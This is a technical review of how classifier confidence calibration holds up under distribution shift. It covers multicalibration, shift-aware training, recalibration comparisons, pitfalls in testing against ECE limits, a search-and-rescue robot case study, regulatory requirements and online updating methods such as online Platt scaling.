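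The gas sensors whose baseline predicted the next gas are an example. Suppose two gases are equally common, and the baseline points to the correct one 90% of the time in one recording session and 60% of the time in another. If the sessions are pooled in equal parts, a classifier that relies on the baseline with a confidence of 0.75 is perfectly calibrated. Within each session it is off by 15 percentage points, and no other fixed confidence would be right in both. To achieve calibration in both sessions, the developers have to find a classifier that does not use the baseline. If the baseline points to the correct gas only 30% of the time in a third session, the original classifier is overconfident by 45 percentage points, but the classifier calibrated in both earlier sessions avoids this error because it does not use the baseline.

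This works only if the sessions differ in the feature that later causes trouble. If the baseline had been right 90% of the time in both sessions, the classifier would have passed.

Multicalibration applies the same demand to groups of inputs, which may overlap: far objects, objects at night, objects in rain. Let s(x) be the confidence at input x, and let R be 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if not. A function h describes each group, for example by being 1 for far objects and 0 for all others. The classifier is multicalibrated to within α if, for every h in the collection,

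|E[h(X) (R − s(X))]| < α

To control the error at each confidence level as well, the collection must include combinations such as "far objects with a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8".

A program can achieve this without retraining the classifier. It finds the group with the largest average gap between outcome and prediction, adjusts that group's predictions to reduce the gap, and repeats until no gap exceeds the tolerance, α. Ye and Li (2026) proved in *Multicalibration Boosting* that this procedure stops after finitely many steps, given a suitable loss function and enough data. In their result, the amount of data needed grows with 1/α², so a tolerance ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many examples.

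The connection to shift comes from the weights. Under covariate shift, the average gap between accuracy and confidence in live data equals the weighted average in held-out data:

live E[R − s(X)] = held-out E[w(X) (R − s(X))]

In the vehicle example, w is 1/2 times the function for near objects plus 2 times the function for far ones. If the classifier is multicalibrated on both groups to within α, the live gap is therefore below 2.5α. With α = 0.01, the gap is below 2.5 percentage points, compared with 15 for the merely calibrated classifier. The developers did not have to know that the vehicle would move to open country, because the same argument works for any shift whose weights they could build from the groups' functions.

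Kim and colleagues developed this idea in 2022 and called it universal adaptability. According to Ye and Li, multicalibrated predictors in such studies performed about as well as, and often better than, reweighting for the specific new population. Kim and colleagues used health surveys, so this is not evidence about sensors. The 2026 theory relaxes the original assumptions and adds a term for shifts that can be only imperfectly described using the groups. The error bound grows with the distance between the true weights and the closest weights the groups can produce.

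The protection is weak for rare groups. If the live data consist entirely of a group that made up a fraction q of the held-out data, the bound is α/q. With α = 0.01, the bound is 2 percentage points for a group that made up half of the held-out data and 50 percentage points for one that made up 2%. In simulations by Ye and Li, using finer groups improved calibration but could make predictions slightly worse overall when each group contained few examples. Like weighting, the method assumes that the meaning of each input stays the same.

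### Matching confidence levels between settings

In May 2026, Dong and colleagues introduced a training method called Expectation Consistency Loss. It is based on their condition for calibration to hold under a covariate shift, which is that weight and accuracy have zero covariance at each confidence level. The method uses labelled data from the old setting and unlabelled inputs from the new one.

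An extra output on the network learns from the labelled data to estimate the chance that a prediction is correct. The method sorts both sets of inputs into groups by confidence and compares the average estimates:

loss = Σⱼ (share of new inputs in group j) × |average estimate for old inputs − average estimate for new inputs|

Training minimises this term together with the ordinary classification loss. If an easy old input and a difficult new one have the same confidence, the added term pushes the network to give them different confidences.

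The table shows the ECE in the old setting, the ECE in the new setting without the method, and the ECE in the new setting with it.

| Old setting → new setting | Old setting | New setting | New setting, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two digit collections → handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.5% | 16.2% | 7.9% |
| Art, cartoons and sketches → photographs | 3.8% | 22.3% | 6.9% |
| ImageNet photographs → sketches | 1.5% | 55.8% | 12.9% |

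Elsewhere, the paper reports the first column's three values, with the same standard deviations, as the error in the new setting after recalibration with that setting's labels, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong. The increase in the second column is so large that this hardly affects the conclusion.

The method beat TransCal, an earlier importance-weighting method, which left the error on photographs at 22.2% and reduced the error on sketches only to 32.7%. Accuracy rose or fell by at most about two percentage points. But when the new setting was photographs of house numbers, the same type of network that did well on handwritten digits still had an ECE of 36.8%, down from 68.2%.

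The extra output has no labels from the new setting, so it must extrapolate when the new inputs look nothing like the old ones. Few photographs resemble a pencil sketch, so the theory gives little reason to expect the improvement on sketches, and the experiment supports the method better than the theory does. Dong and colleagues did not test it on physical sensors or on changes in what an input means.

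### A comparison on changed scanners and other real shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues compared many of these methods on changes that happen in practice. This makes their study more useful for choosing a method than most tests, which use artificial distortions or datasets that differ in obvious ways. They trained 420 networks for eight tasks. In one, they trained networks to assess breast density on images from one mammography scanner and tested them on images from five others. In another, the retinal images came from equipment ranging from high-quality scanners to mobile phones. The remaining tasks involved chest X-rays, differently stained tissue, animals photographed by cameras in new places, new varieties of familiar animals and objects, and drawings in place of photographs.

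For single networks trained from scratch, recalibrating with unrelated images gave the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks. For networks fine-tuned from foundation models, temperature scaling with unrelated images gave the best calibration on six of the eight tasks when averaged across ordinary and shifted data.

More elaborate methods added little. Energy-based calibration, which was designed for shifted data, computes a separate temperature for each image from the size of the network's raw scores, and it normally uses unrelated images as well. When Roschewitz and colleagues used the same unrelated images with ordinary temperature scaling, it did at least as well as energy-based calibration. They found no significant differences between the recalibration methods that used unrelated images. Density-aware calibration, which adjusts the temperature according to how far an image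 lies from familiar ones, clearly helped on mammograms, but it made some methods worse on stained tissue and had little effect on three other tasks.

Developers can also discourage high confidence during training. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class from 1 to slightly less, which with five classes and the strength used in the study means 0.96 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. Entropy regularisation penalises outputs that concentrate on one class. Among networks trained from scratch and not recalibrated, those trained with both methods had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On two tasks, their ECE was half that of networks trained the ordinary way. After recalibration, the training method no longer made a consistent difference.

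Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated under shift than their individual members with every recalibration method. The best results overall came from fine-tuning foundation models, fitting a temperature to each one on ordinary held-out data, and then averaging them. Fitting one temperature after averaging was better on ordinary data for five tasks but worse under shift. Unrelated images often made ensembles worse.

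A margin of underconfidence would explain both results. Averaging calibrated networks lowers confidence and usually raises accuracy, so the ensemble starts out underconfident. A temperature fitted afterwards removes this margin, and unrelated images add a second margin on top of it.

On five of the eight tasks, the same mechanism that improved calibration under shift worsened it on images like those used for development. This trade-off was strongest for the methods that used unrelated images. A gate with a fixed threshold would therefore act less often than it should while conditions stay normal. If a fault detector rarely encounters a shift, its owner might reasonably decide against the protection.

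The study probably makes the unrelated images look somewhat more effective than they would be in practice, for two reasons. Roschewitz and colleagues chose the one-to-ten proportion after comparing different proportions on the shifted data, which a developer could not do before deployment. All eight tasks also use images, for which unrelated examples are easy to find, while what would count as an unrelated reading for a pressure sensor is less obvious.

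### Object detectors in fog and at night

Simple recalibration has also done well for object detectors. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, compared it with newer methods that train a detector from scratch to be calibrated. They found that on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, a detector recalibrated with isotonic regression had a detection calibration error more than 7 points lower than that of one of the best specially trained detectors.

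*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* reports tests of object detectors on street scenes with artificial fog. Isotonic regression reduced their calibration error, measured with the position of each bounding box taken into account, from 18.5 to 10.0. This is a substantial improvement from a method that needs little computation, but it does not show that recalibration corrected the error caused by fog. A detector can be miscalibrated in clear weather too, and correcting that part of the error would help in both conditions. The fog still made the detectors worse at placing boxes.

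*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* goes further and uses labelled images from each kind of weather to set a separate confidence threshold for it. The aim is to miss at most 20% of objects on average. For each kind of weather, the method picks the highest threshold that meets a slightly stricter limit on the labelled images, to account for their limited number. With 100 images, for example, the average share of missed objects must be at most 19.2%. The 20% limit is then guaranteed on average for new images if they come from the same distribution as the labelled ones for that weather.

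With a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in real fog. With a separate threshold for each condition, it missed between 18.8% and 19.4% in every condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. But choosing the right threshold requires identifying the weather, and the paper's attempts to do this from the camera alone could not distinguish fog from other conditions.

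Night was much harder, and a threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects after dark. Separate thresholds brought the misses back within the limit, but only by accepting boxes with such low confidence that the detector raised 43 to 117 false alarms per image, far too many for a car to brake for each.

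## The view that a limit on calibration error should decide whether a classifier is used

Every method of preparing a classifier for shift assumes something about the live data. A simpler policy is to measure calibration error on labelled data and reject the classifier if the error exceeds a fixed limit, such as an ECE of 0.05. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, describe one version. Developers train a model on half of their data and measure its calibration error on the other half. If the error is below the limit by a safe margin, they use the model. Otherwise they use a constant forecast, which gives every input the same probability.

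A numerical limit is easy to audit because anyone with a list of confidences and outcomes can recompute the ECE without seeing the network. A manufacturer can also compare a new version with the old one, provided both ECEs are computed from the same test data with the same grouping of confidences. After release, the same limit can be used as an alarm threshold.

A low ECE also limits how much money bad probabilities can waste. Suppose a needless inspection of a pump costs €100 and a missed fault costs €900. The standard rule is then to inspect when the probability of a fault exceeds 0.1. Rossellini and colleagues prove that the extra cost per decision of following such a rule, compared with the best rule based on the same scores, is at most the ECE times the sum of the two costs. (The ECE here compares the probability of a fault with the frequency of faults.) The sum is €1,000, so an ECE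 of 0.05 caps the avoidable loss at €50 per decision. This cap is loose, since inspecting every time costs at most €100 per decision, but it lets the owner derive an ECE limit from costs instead of picking a round number.

### Which data the limit applies to

A limit on calibration error that is checked on held-out data covers only the distribution those data came from, so it gives no protection against shift. The mean ECE of the blood-cell classifiers rose from 0.004 to 0.35 on images from other sources. They would pass a limit of 0.05 and then have seven times that error in use.

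Testing on labelled data from the deployment is much better evidence, and a silent trial run like the one Youssef and colleagues propose for hospitals can supply that data. But a summer trial doesn't test the classifier in snow, and a result can go out of date, as it did for the heart-surgery model whose overestimate of deaths grew from a factor of 1.4 to 2.7. The labelled cases may also be a biased sample. If engineers open a valve only after an alarm, they learn how often alarms are right but can't tell how often the classifier misses a fault.

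### How chance alone can fail a good classifier

Suppose developers test a perfectly calibrated classifier on 500 independent readings, all with a confidence near 80%, and sort them into 15 equal groups. Each group has about 33 readings, of which around 27 should be correct. By chance, the number correct varies with a standard deviation of 2.3, or 7 percentage points of accuracy, so a group's accuracy differs from the expected 80% by about 5.5 points on average. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the sizes of these differences regardless of direction, so the classifier gets an ECE of about 0.055 even though it is perfectly calibrated. It would exceed a limit of 0.05 in about seven out of ten such tests.

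For n readings in M equal groups with a confidence near c, the general formula is

ECE by chance ≈ 0.8 × √(c(1 − c)M/n)

The table gives the result for a confidence of 80%. (For very small groups the formula is slightly too high, and the table corrects for this.)

| Readings | 5 groups | 15 groups | 100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.032 | 0.055 | 0.13 |
| 2,000 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.032 |

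The pump classifier from the first section had an ECE of 0.069 on 1,000 readings in three groups. Chance alone would produce about 0.015, so its miscalibration is almost certainly real.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied this bias by fitting smooth curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers and generating artificial test sets from the curves. Because they had chosen the curves, they knew the true calibration error and could compare it with the measured ECE. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which most deserve to pass. In a separate simulation, they found that detecting a miscalibration of 2% takes more than 10,000 examples. With fewer than 500, a test can reliably detect only miscalibration above 10%.

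Sensor data makes this harder because neighbouring readings are not independent. A test on 10,000 of the overlapping windows from the rocket-engine valves would look large but cover only 100 seconds of signal.

### How the grouping changes the result

Using fewer groups reduces the effect of chance but lets opposite errors cancel. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example with 1,000 predictions. The classifier has a confidence of 0.52 on 450 of them and is always wrong, and a confidence of 0.58 on the other 550 and is always right. With ten groups of equal width, all the predictions fall in the group from 0.5 to 0.6. Their mean confidence is 0.553 and their accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003. If the two confidence values had separate groups, the ECE would be 0.465.

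Grouping can therefore bias ECE in either direction. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022) prove in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View* that computing ECE amounts to fitting a jagged curve to the test data, with one piece per group, and measuring its distance from the diagonal. The curve follows the noise if it has too many pieces and misses real errors if it has too few. They suggest choosing the number of groups by cross-validation, fitting the curve on part of the test data and keeping the number of groups that best predicts the rest.

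Roelofs and colleagues recommend groups with equal numbers of predictions. Most image classifiers are very confident most of the time, so groups of equal width put nearly everything in the top group and leave the others almost empty. Their own estimator uses as many equally filled groups as it can while accuracy still rises from each group to the next. They used it to choose among three recalibration methods for each of the ten classifiers, and it picked the best one seven times, compared with three times for ordinary ECE. (They judged which was best from the fitted curves, so this is not independent of their assumptions.)

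The choice of grouping can also change how methods rank. Nixon and colleagues ranked eight recalibration methods for a network trained on CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling came first by ordinary ECE, but fifth when the groups had equal numbers of predictions. A rule that requires "ECE below 0.05" without specifying the groups lets developers choose whichever grouping meets the limit.

### Measures that a test can verify

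No way of grouping readings by confidence solves the problem completely. If a classifier gives every reading a slightly different confidence, the test data contain only one outcome for each value. In principle, the true accuracy could jump between neighbouring confidence values, and no finite test would reveal it.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, make this result precise for squared ECE, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose the classifier's confidence takes a continuous range of values around c. For any estimator of squared ECE and any sample size, there are distributions on which the estimate is wrong on average by c(1 − c)/2, or very nearly that much. At c = 0.5 this is 0.125, whereas a classifier that is off by 5 percentage points everywhere has a squared ECE of 0.0025. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *T-Cal*,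 prove that detecting miscalibration requires assuming a limit on how abruptly accuracy changes with confidence, not just that it changes continuously.

This is less of a problem in practice, because higher scores from a trained classifier usually mean higher accuracy. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary ECE with three more rigorous methods on four simulated classifiers. Ordinary ECE was very competitive on three of the classifiers, but on the fourth its error stayed large regardless of the amount of data. A developer with real data would not know which case applied.

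The proposed remedy is to add a small random amount to each score, which guarantees that accuracy changes smoothly with the new score. This smoothness makes it possible to calculate an upper bound on the calibration error that holds with a stated probability. Changes of around 0.016 to the scores barely affected how well three real classifiers separated the classes. But getting the bound to within 0.01 or 0.02 of the true error takes about ten million labelled examples, which few pump owners will ever have.

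A simpler remedy is to round the confidence to a few levels and have the device act on the rounded value. Each level then collects many outcomes, so ECE can be measured without further assumptions. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain that the number of levels should grow with the cube root of the number of readings, so about 10 levels suit 1,000 readings and 100 suit a million. They also propose a new measure with soft boundaries between levels and prove that its sampling error shrinks at a nearly optimal rate.

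Rossellini and colleagues propose replacing ECE with the cutoff calibration error, which is easier to estimate. For every range of confidence values, one adds up the differences between outcome and confidence over the predictions in that range and divides by the total number of predictions. The cutoff calibration error is the largest absolute result. In the pump example, the worst range is everything above 0.7, with a value of 0.024 + 0.035 = 0.059. The measure suits a gate, which acts on everything above a threshold. It also detects the miscalibration in the example from Nixon and colleagues, because a narrow range around 0.52 gives 0.45 × 0.52 = 0.23.

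Rossellini and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the estimate from n readings is within

(20 + √(2 ln(1/δ))) / √n

of the true value, whatever the distribution. For δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.22 with 10,000 readings. With 500 it is 1.0, which is no guarantee at all. A developer would need about 200,000 readings to reduce it to 0.05, and more to pass a limit of 0.05. The bound has to cover the worst possible distribution, so the actual error is usually much smaller, but the proof does not help anyone with a few thousand labels.

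Chatterjee and Barber sort the predictions by confidence instead of grouping them. They subtract each prediction's confidence from its outcome, multiply each difference by the next one in the list, and average the products. If the classifier is calibrated, the products average out to zero. Where a classifier is overconfident, neighbouring differences tend to both be negative, so their products tend to be positive. On average, this measure never exceeds the squared ECE, so it does not have the upward bias that makes good classifiers fail.

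### A sounder rule

A limit can still work with a few hundred or a few thousand labels if it applies to the decision the device actually makes. For a gate, the main question is how far confidence exceeds accuracy among the predictions that trigger an action. One can calculate an upper bound on this overconfidence:

upper bound = mean confidence − accuracy + 1.645 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n)

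The last term allows for chance, and the factor 1.645 makes the bound hold about 95% of the time. The classifier passes if the upper bound is below 0.05. With 550 independent readings and an accuracy of 80%, the last term is 0.028, so the measured overconfidence has to be below 0.022. A perfectly calibrated classifier passes about 90% of the time, and one that is overconfident by 5 points passes about 5% of the time. A classifier that is truly overconfident by 3 points would need about 3,400 readings to pass 90% of the time.

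This test needs far fewer readings than ECE because it uses one group. Opposite errors can cancel out in that group, so it makes sense to repeat the test in two or three bands of confidence, each with its own minimum sample. The developers should choose the bands before they see the results.

The burden of proof matters as much as the formula. In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) suggest that if the interval for a model's ECE includes zero, its provider can argue that the model is indistinguishable from a calibrated one. Making this a condition of release would reward small tests, because almost any interval includes zero when there are few readings. Requiring the upper end of the interval to lie below the limit would instead give developers a reason to collect more labels. Sun and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals,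 which are made by repeatedly resampling the test data, contain the true value less often than they should, especially when the calibration error is small and a classifier is therefore likely to pass.

Counting only overconfidence also avoids rejecting a classifier for being underconfident. On ordinary images, the underconfident ConvNeXt had an ECE of 0.094 and the older ViT had one of 0.038. A limit of 0.05 would have rejected ConvNeXt and accepted ViT, although ConvNeXt held up better under shift.

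In *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Sumler, Devlin and colleagues also argue that overconfidence is worse than underconfidence, and propose a measure that gives overconfidence more weight. For a classifier that is right 80% of the time, a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.22 to the measure and a confidence of 0.7 subtracts 0.085. Enough underconfident predictions can therefore cancel out a group of overconfident ones. A one-sided test in each band does not have this weakness.

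Separate tests for each condition are necessary because a failure in a rare condition may barely change the average. The LiDAR network MinkUNet had an ECE of 2.5% on clean scans of one dataset and 13.8% in simulated snow. If snow made up a tenth of the test data, the combined ECE would be at most 3.6%, and the network would meet a 5% limit. However, requiring a pass in every condition also makes it harder for a good classifier to pass. With ten conditions and a 90% chance of passing each, a perfectly calibrated classifier passes them all only 35% of the time. Using about 1,000 readings per condition instead of 550 would raise its chance of passing all ten to 90%.

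An alarm for a classifier in use should go off only when the data show that the error is above the limit. If it went off whenever the data failed to show that the error was below the limit, it would sound every time labels were scarce. Even with the first rule, monthly tests with a 5% false alarm rate would produce at least one false alarm in 46% of years. Owners also have to decide in advance whether to respond to an alarm by switching the classifier off or by updating it, as hospitals do with some clinical models.

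A limit on calibration error can never be the only condition for using a classifier. The constant forecast that Rossellini and colleagues fall back on is well calibrated but useless. A classifier can also achieve a low calibration error by making predictions only in easy cases.

### A segmenter that labelled 1% of the scene

Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues reported an example of this in *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, presented at a workshop in August 2026. They tested two networks from a four-legged search-and-rescue robot on 52 simulated images of a disaster arena and 72 photographs of the real arena.

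The first network, YOLOv8m-seg, is a segmenter, which marks the pixels that belong to each kind of object or surface. It leaves a pixel unlabelled if its confidence there is too low. It labelled 6% of the pixels in the simulated images and only 1% in the real ones, and accuracy and ECE cover only labelled pixels. Its accuracy was 54% on the simulated images and 98.5% on the real ones, and its ECE was 0.448 and 0.035 respectively. The better scores on the real images don't show that the network works far better in reality, because they describe only the few places where it was almost certain. A robot would have had no information about the other 99% of the scene.

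This network would have met a limit of 0.05 on the measured ECE and been approved for real use. It would have failed a rule requiring the whole 95% confidence interval to be below 0.05, because the interval ran from 0.007 to 0.058. But the upper end was only slightly above the limit, and with more photographs the network might well have passed. Requiring a minimum share of labelled pixels would have revealed the problem directly.

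The second network, BCPNN, must assign a terrain type to each small square patch of the image. Its accuracy was 60% in simulation and 58% in reality, and its ECE rose from 0.385 to 0.403, so it would have been ruled out under any reasonable limit on ECE. Since it was consistently overconfident, its mean confidence must have been about 98% or 99% in both settings.

It is less clear whether its calibration got worse. Treating the roughly 19,000 patches as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.005 to 0.032 for the increase in calibration error. But patches from the same image resemble each other. When Argüello Ron and colleagues resampled whole images instead, the interval ran from −0.022 to 0.059, which includes zero. It was about three times as wide, so the patches gave only about as much information about the increase as a ninth as many independent patches would have.

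They also fitted three recalibration methods on separate simulated images. The table gives the ECE before and after.

| Recalibration | BCPNN, simulated | BCPNN, real | YOLO, simulated | YOLO, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.385 | 0.403 | 0.448 | 0.035 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.201 | 0.642 |
| Platt scaling | 0.046 | 0.073 | 0.301 | 0.245 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.044 | 0.071 | 0.301 | 0.248 |

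For BCPNN, all three calibration methods carried over well to the real images, presumably because it was overconfident in the same way there as in simulation, but they would not have brought its calibration error under a limit of 0.05. For YOLO, temperature scaling divided the scores by about 19 to correct its overconfidence in simulation. YOLO classified nearly all the labelled pixels in the real images correctly, so the same correction made it extremely underconfident on them.

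Argüello Ron and colleagues then tried conformal prediction on BCPNN. This method outputs a set of classes designed to contain the true class at a chosen rate. Their version computes a score for each labelled example by adding up the classifier's probabilities from the most likely class down to the true one. For a target of 90%, the threshold is the value that 90% of these scores do not exceed. For a new input, the method adds up the probabilities in the same order and includes every class whose running total stays within the threshold. The table shows the share of sets that contained the true class on real images and the average number of classes per set, out of five.

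| Method | Target 95% | Target 90% | Target 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100%, 5.0 classes | 100%, 5.0 classes | 100%, 5.0 classes |
| Weighted for covariate shift | 100%, 5.0 classes | 100%, 5.0 classes | 100%, 5.0 classes |
| With a fitted temperature | 100%, 5.0 classes | 93.0%, 4.0 classes | 79.4%, 2.5 classes |
| Adaptive | 95.7%, 4.2 classes | 90.7%, 3.5 classes | 80.6%, 2.5 classes |

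The standard method failed because BCPNN gives almost all its probability to one class. The method adds up the class probabilities, from largest to smallest, until it reaches the true class, so the total is nearly 1 whether or not BCPNN's top class is correct. For 87% of the examples, the total was within a ten-millionth of 1. The threshold therefore became 1, and every set included every class. These sets always contain the true class, but the robot cannot use them to narrow down which class it is.

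The adaptive method makes the sets larger after misses and smaller after successes, and it came close to every target. Argüello Ron and colleagues recommend using it on the robot, alongside a temperature fitted beforehand. This seems optimistic, because the method requires feedback on whether each set contained the true class, and a robot in a collapsed building has nobody to provide it. A set of three or four classes out of five is also little help in choosing where to step.

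### What the law asks for

Argüello Ron and colleagues relate their results to the EU AI Act. A robot like theirs may count as a high-risk system under Article 6, depending on its use, though they do not claim that the Act classifies their prototype as one. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lifecycle, and Article 13 requires them to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output. Argüello Ron and colleagues think these duties can work in practice only if developers disclose a model's calibration and the share of the scene it labels, along with its accuracy.

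The word "appropriate" doesn't set a numerical limit, so a developer who relies on a limit of 0.05 has to justify it. The developer could base the limit on the consequences of wrong decisions. Sumler and colleagues note that ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unacceptable risk, and a limit chosen this way fits that definition better than one borrowed from another project. A 2026 draft on benchmark tests for AI from NIST, the US standards institute, supports reporting an interval with the result, because it lists statistical analysis and uncertainty quantification as a recommended practice.

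The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance after sale. Providers could use this data to detect excessive calibration error, but only if it includes true labels or somebody finds a reliable way to estimate the error without labels.

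## The view that probabilities should be recalibrated after deployment

A provider that collects labels to check a classifier in use can also use them to correct it. Some researchers therefore favour recalibrating the classifier on labelled readings from the live stream, and repeating this as the stream changes. They argue that developers who prepare for shift have to guess how the live data will differ, while even a small labelled sample from the stream lets them measure the difference. In the blood-cell experiment, for example, a temperature fitted with labels from the new source worked far better than one fitted on the original microscope system.

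Supporters of this view also argue that recalibration should need far fewer labels than retraining, because it usually estimates one or two numbers, while retraining a network can mean estimating millions.

### How many labels it takes

Suppose a classifier gives a group of predictions a confidence near 80%. With n independent labels, the standard error of the group's measured accuracy is about 0.4/√n, which is 4 percentage points for 100 labels and 2 points for 400. A hundred labels are therefore enough to correct a large error, such as the two-state sensor's 19-point overconfidence after its noise doubled. If the classifier is only 2 points off, a correction based on 100 labels will probably increase the error.

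More flexible corrections need more labels. In *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, Sun, Song and Hero (2023) studied a method that sorts scores into groups and replaces each score with the share of positive cases in its group. In one simulation, positive cases made up 50% of the old data and 10% of the new. The table gives the mean squared difference between the recalibrated probability and the best probability obtainable from the score. Part of this error is miscalibration, and the rest comes from giving all scores in a group the same value.

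| Labels used | Miscalibration | Loss from grouping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 old | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.019 |
| 100 new | 0.002 | 0.049 | 0.051 |
| Both | 0.0002 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The 100 new labels produced much better calibration than the 1,000 old ones but a larger total error, because they were enough for only a few coarse groups. The best method fitted the groups on the old labels and used the new ones only to estimate how common positive cases had become. It then adjusted the odds for that change, multiplying them by about 1/9. Sun, Song and Hero show that, with plenty of old data, reducing the total error tenfold takes about ten times as many new labels with this method, but about 32 times as many when using new labels alone. The method works only for a pure label shift. A sensor fault would also change the readings typical of each class, which would make the old groups wrong.

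So a few new labels are worth more than a large held-out set only if the correction is simple enough for them to support.

### The updating loop

In *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) propose monitoring and updating a prediction model continually instead of developing it once. For a sensor classifier, the operator stores every score and attaches the true label when it arrives. At intervals, the operator measures the calibration error on recent labelled cases and, if necessary, fits a new recalibration function. The new function replaces the current one if it performs better on labelled cases that were not used to fit it. This process needs only scores and labels, so a plant can delete the raw sensor recordings or keep them private.

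Frequent recalibration makes calibration harder to check, because each version may make only a few predictions before it is replaced. Jenkins and colleagues suggest prequential testing, which evaluates each prediction as it was made, before its label is used in any update. The result reflects the performance of the whole updating system, including any bad updates.

The operator also has to choose the length of the window. A short window gives a noisy estimate and a long one gives an outdated estimate. If accuracy changes steadily, the average over a window describes the stream as it was in the middle of the window. Let r be the change in accuracy per label, n the number of labels in the window and c the accuracy. Then

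squared error ≈ (rn/2)² + c(1 − c)/n

and the best window length is

n = (2c(1 − c)/r²)^(1/3)

The table shows the error for an accuracy near 80% that falls by 1 percentage point every 100 labels.

| Labels in window | Error from old data | Error from chance | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.3 points | 5.7 points | 5.7 points |
| 300 | 1.5 points | 2.3 points | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 5.0 points | 1.3 points | 5.2 points |

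The best window length is about 320 labels, or about 80 if the drift were eight times faster. But nobody knows the drift rate r in advance, and drift is rarely so steady, so operators usually have to choose the window by testing several lengths on past data.

An alternative to discarding old data is to let its influence fade. Bayesian updating starts each estimate from the previous one, and a "forgetting factor" slightly below 1 makes that previous estimate more uncertain at each update. New labels then change the estimate gradually.

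### Updating after every label

*Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2023) avoids windows by adjusting the slope a and offset b of Platt scaling after every label. The method is for two classes, but one can apply it to the predicted class by treating "the prediction is correct" as the event. If f is the classifier's probability for the event, the recalibrated probability is p = sigmoid(a·z + b), where z = log(f/(1 − f)).

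When the outcome y arrives (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), the method computes how the logarithmic loss changes with a and b:

g = (p − y) × (z, 1)

It adds the products of the entries of g to a 2-by-2 matrix A, which starts as 100 times the identity matrix, and updates the parameters:

new (a, b) = old (a, b) − 10 × A⁻¹g

Suppose a starts at 1 and b at 0, and the classifier gives an event a probability of 0.90. If the event does not happen, a falls to 0.81 and b to −0.09, so the next score of 0.90 becomes 0.85. If the event happens, that next score becomes 0.905. A surprising outcome therefore has a much larger effect than an expected one. The steps shrink as A grows.

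The guarantee concerns regret, the difference between the method's total loss and that of the best fixed slope and offset, chosen with knowledge of all the outcomes. If the classifier's probabilities stay between 0.01 and 0.99, then after T steps

regret ≤ 2(e^B + 10B) log T + 1

where B limits the size of the slope and offset in the comparison (a² + b² ≤ B²). The bound holds for any sequence of readings and outcomes, including a drifting one. For B = 2, it allows an average excess loss of 0.38 per prediction after 1,000 steps and 0.05 after 10,000. Always answering "50%" gives a loss of 0.69, so the promise means little during the first thousand labels.

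Low regret does not guarantee calibration, because even the best fixed slope and offset may fit badly. If a sensor is overconfident in winter and underconfident in summer, no single slope and offset will be right all year. Gupta and Ramdas suggest that algorithms designed to control regret on recent data could do better under drift.

In their experiments, online Platt scaling adapted well even to severe changes. In one simulation, the inputs moved so far from the training data that the classifier's predictions became the opposite of the truth, and the method learned a negative slope that reversed the predictions. They also sorted four public datasets to create artificial drift, for example by ordering a bank's customers roughly by age. Online Platt scaling had a lower calibration error than the original classifier, fixed Platt scaling, and Platt scaling refitted at regular intervals. Its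 advantage over regular refitting was small on these datasets but large in some simulations.

### Calibration for any sequence of outcomes

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) proved that a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent (consistent with the rules of probability) expects to be well calibrated. Dawid saw this as a problem for the theory of coherence because real forecasters are often miscalibrated, yet a coherent forecaster has to regard their own miscalibration as practically impossible.

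The theorem describes what forecasters expect, which may differ from what happens. Oakes (1985) showed that for any deterministic forecasting rule, some process generates outcomes on which the rule is miscalibrated. For example, it might rain with a probability of 80% whenever the rule gives a 30% chance. Gupta and Ramdas give a simpler process, in which the event happens exactly when its forecast probability is 0.5 or less.

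*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) gets around this by having the forecaster choose partly at random. If the outcome does not depend on that random choice, the forecaster can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence. In a later version, the forecaster chooses between two neighbouring values. Suppose it has rained on slightly more than 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and on slightly less than 40% of the days with a forecast of 40%. Rain today would improve the record at 40% and worsen it at 30%, and a dry day would do the reverse. With suitable odds between the two forecasts, the expected harm to the record is small whether or not it rains.

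This guarantee requires no knowledge of the weather, which is also its weakness. When Gupta and Ramdas ran such a procedure on historical rain data, it ended up forecasting the long-run average every day. Calibration alone therefore cannot distinguish an expert from an uninformative procedure, as *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) points out.

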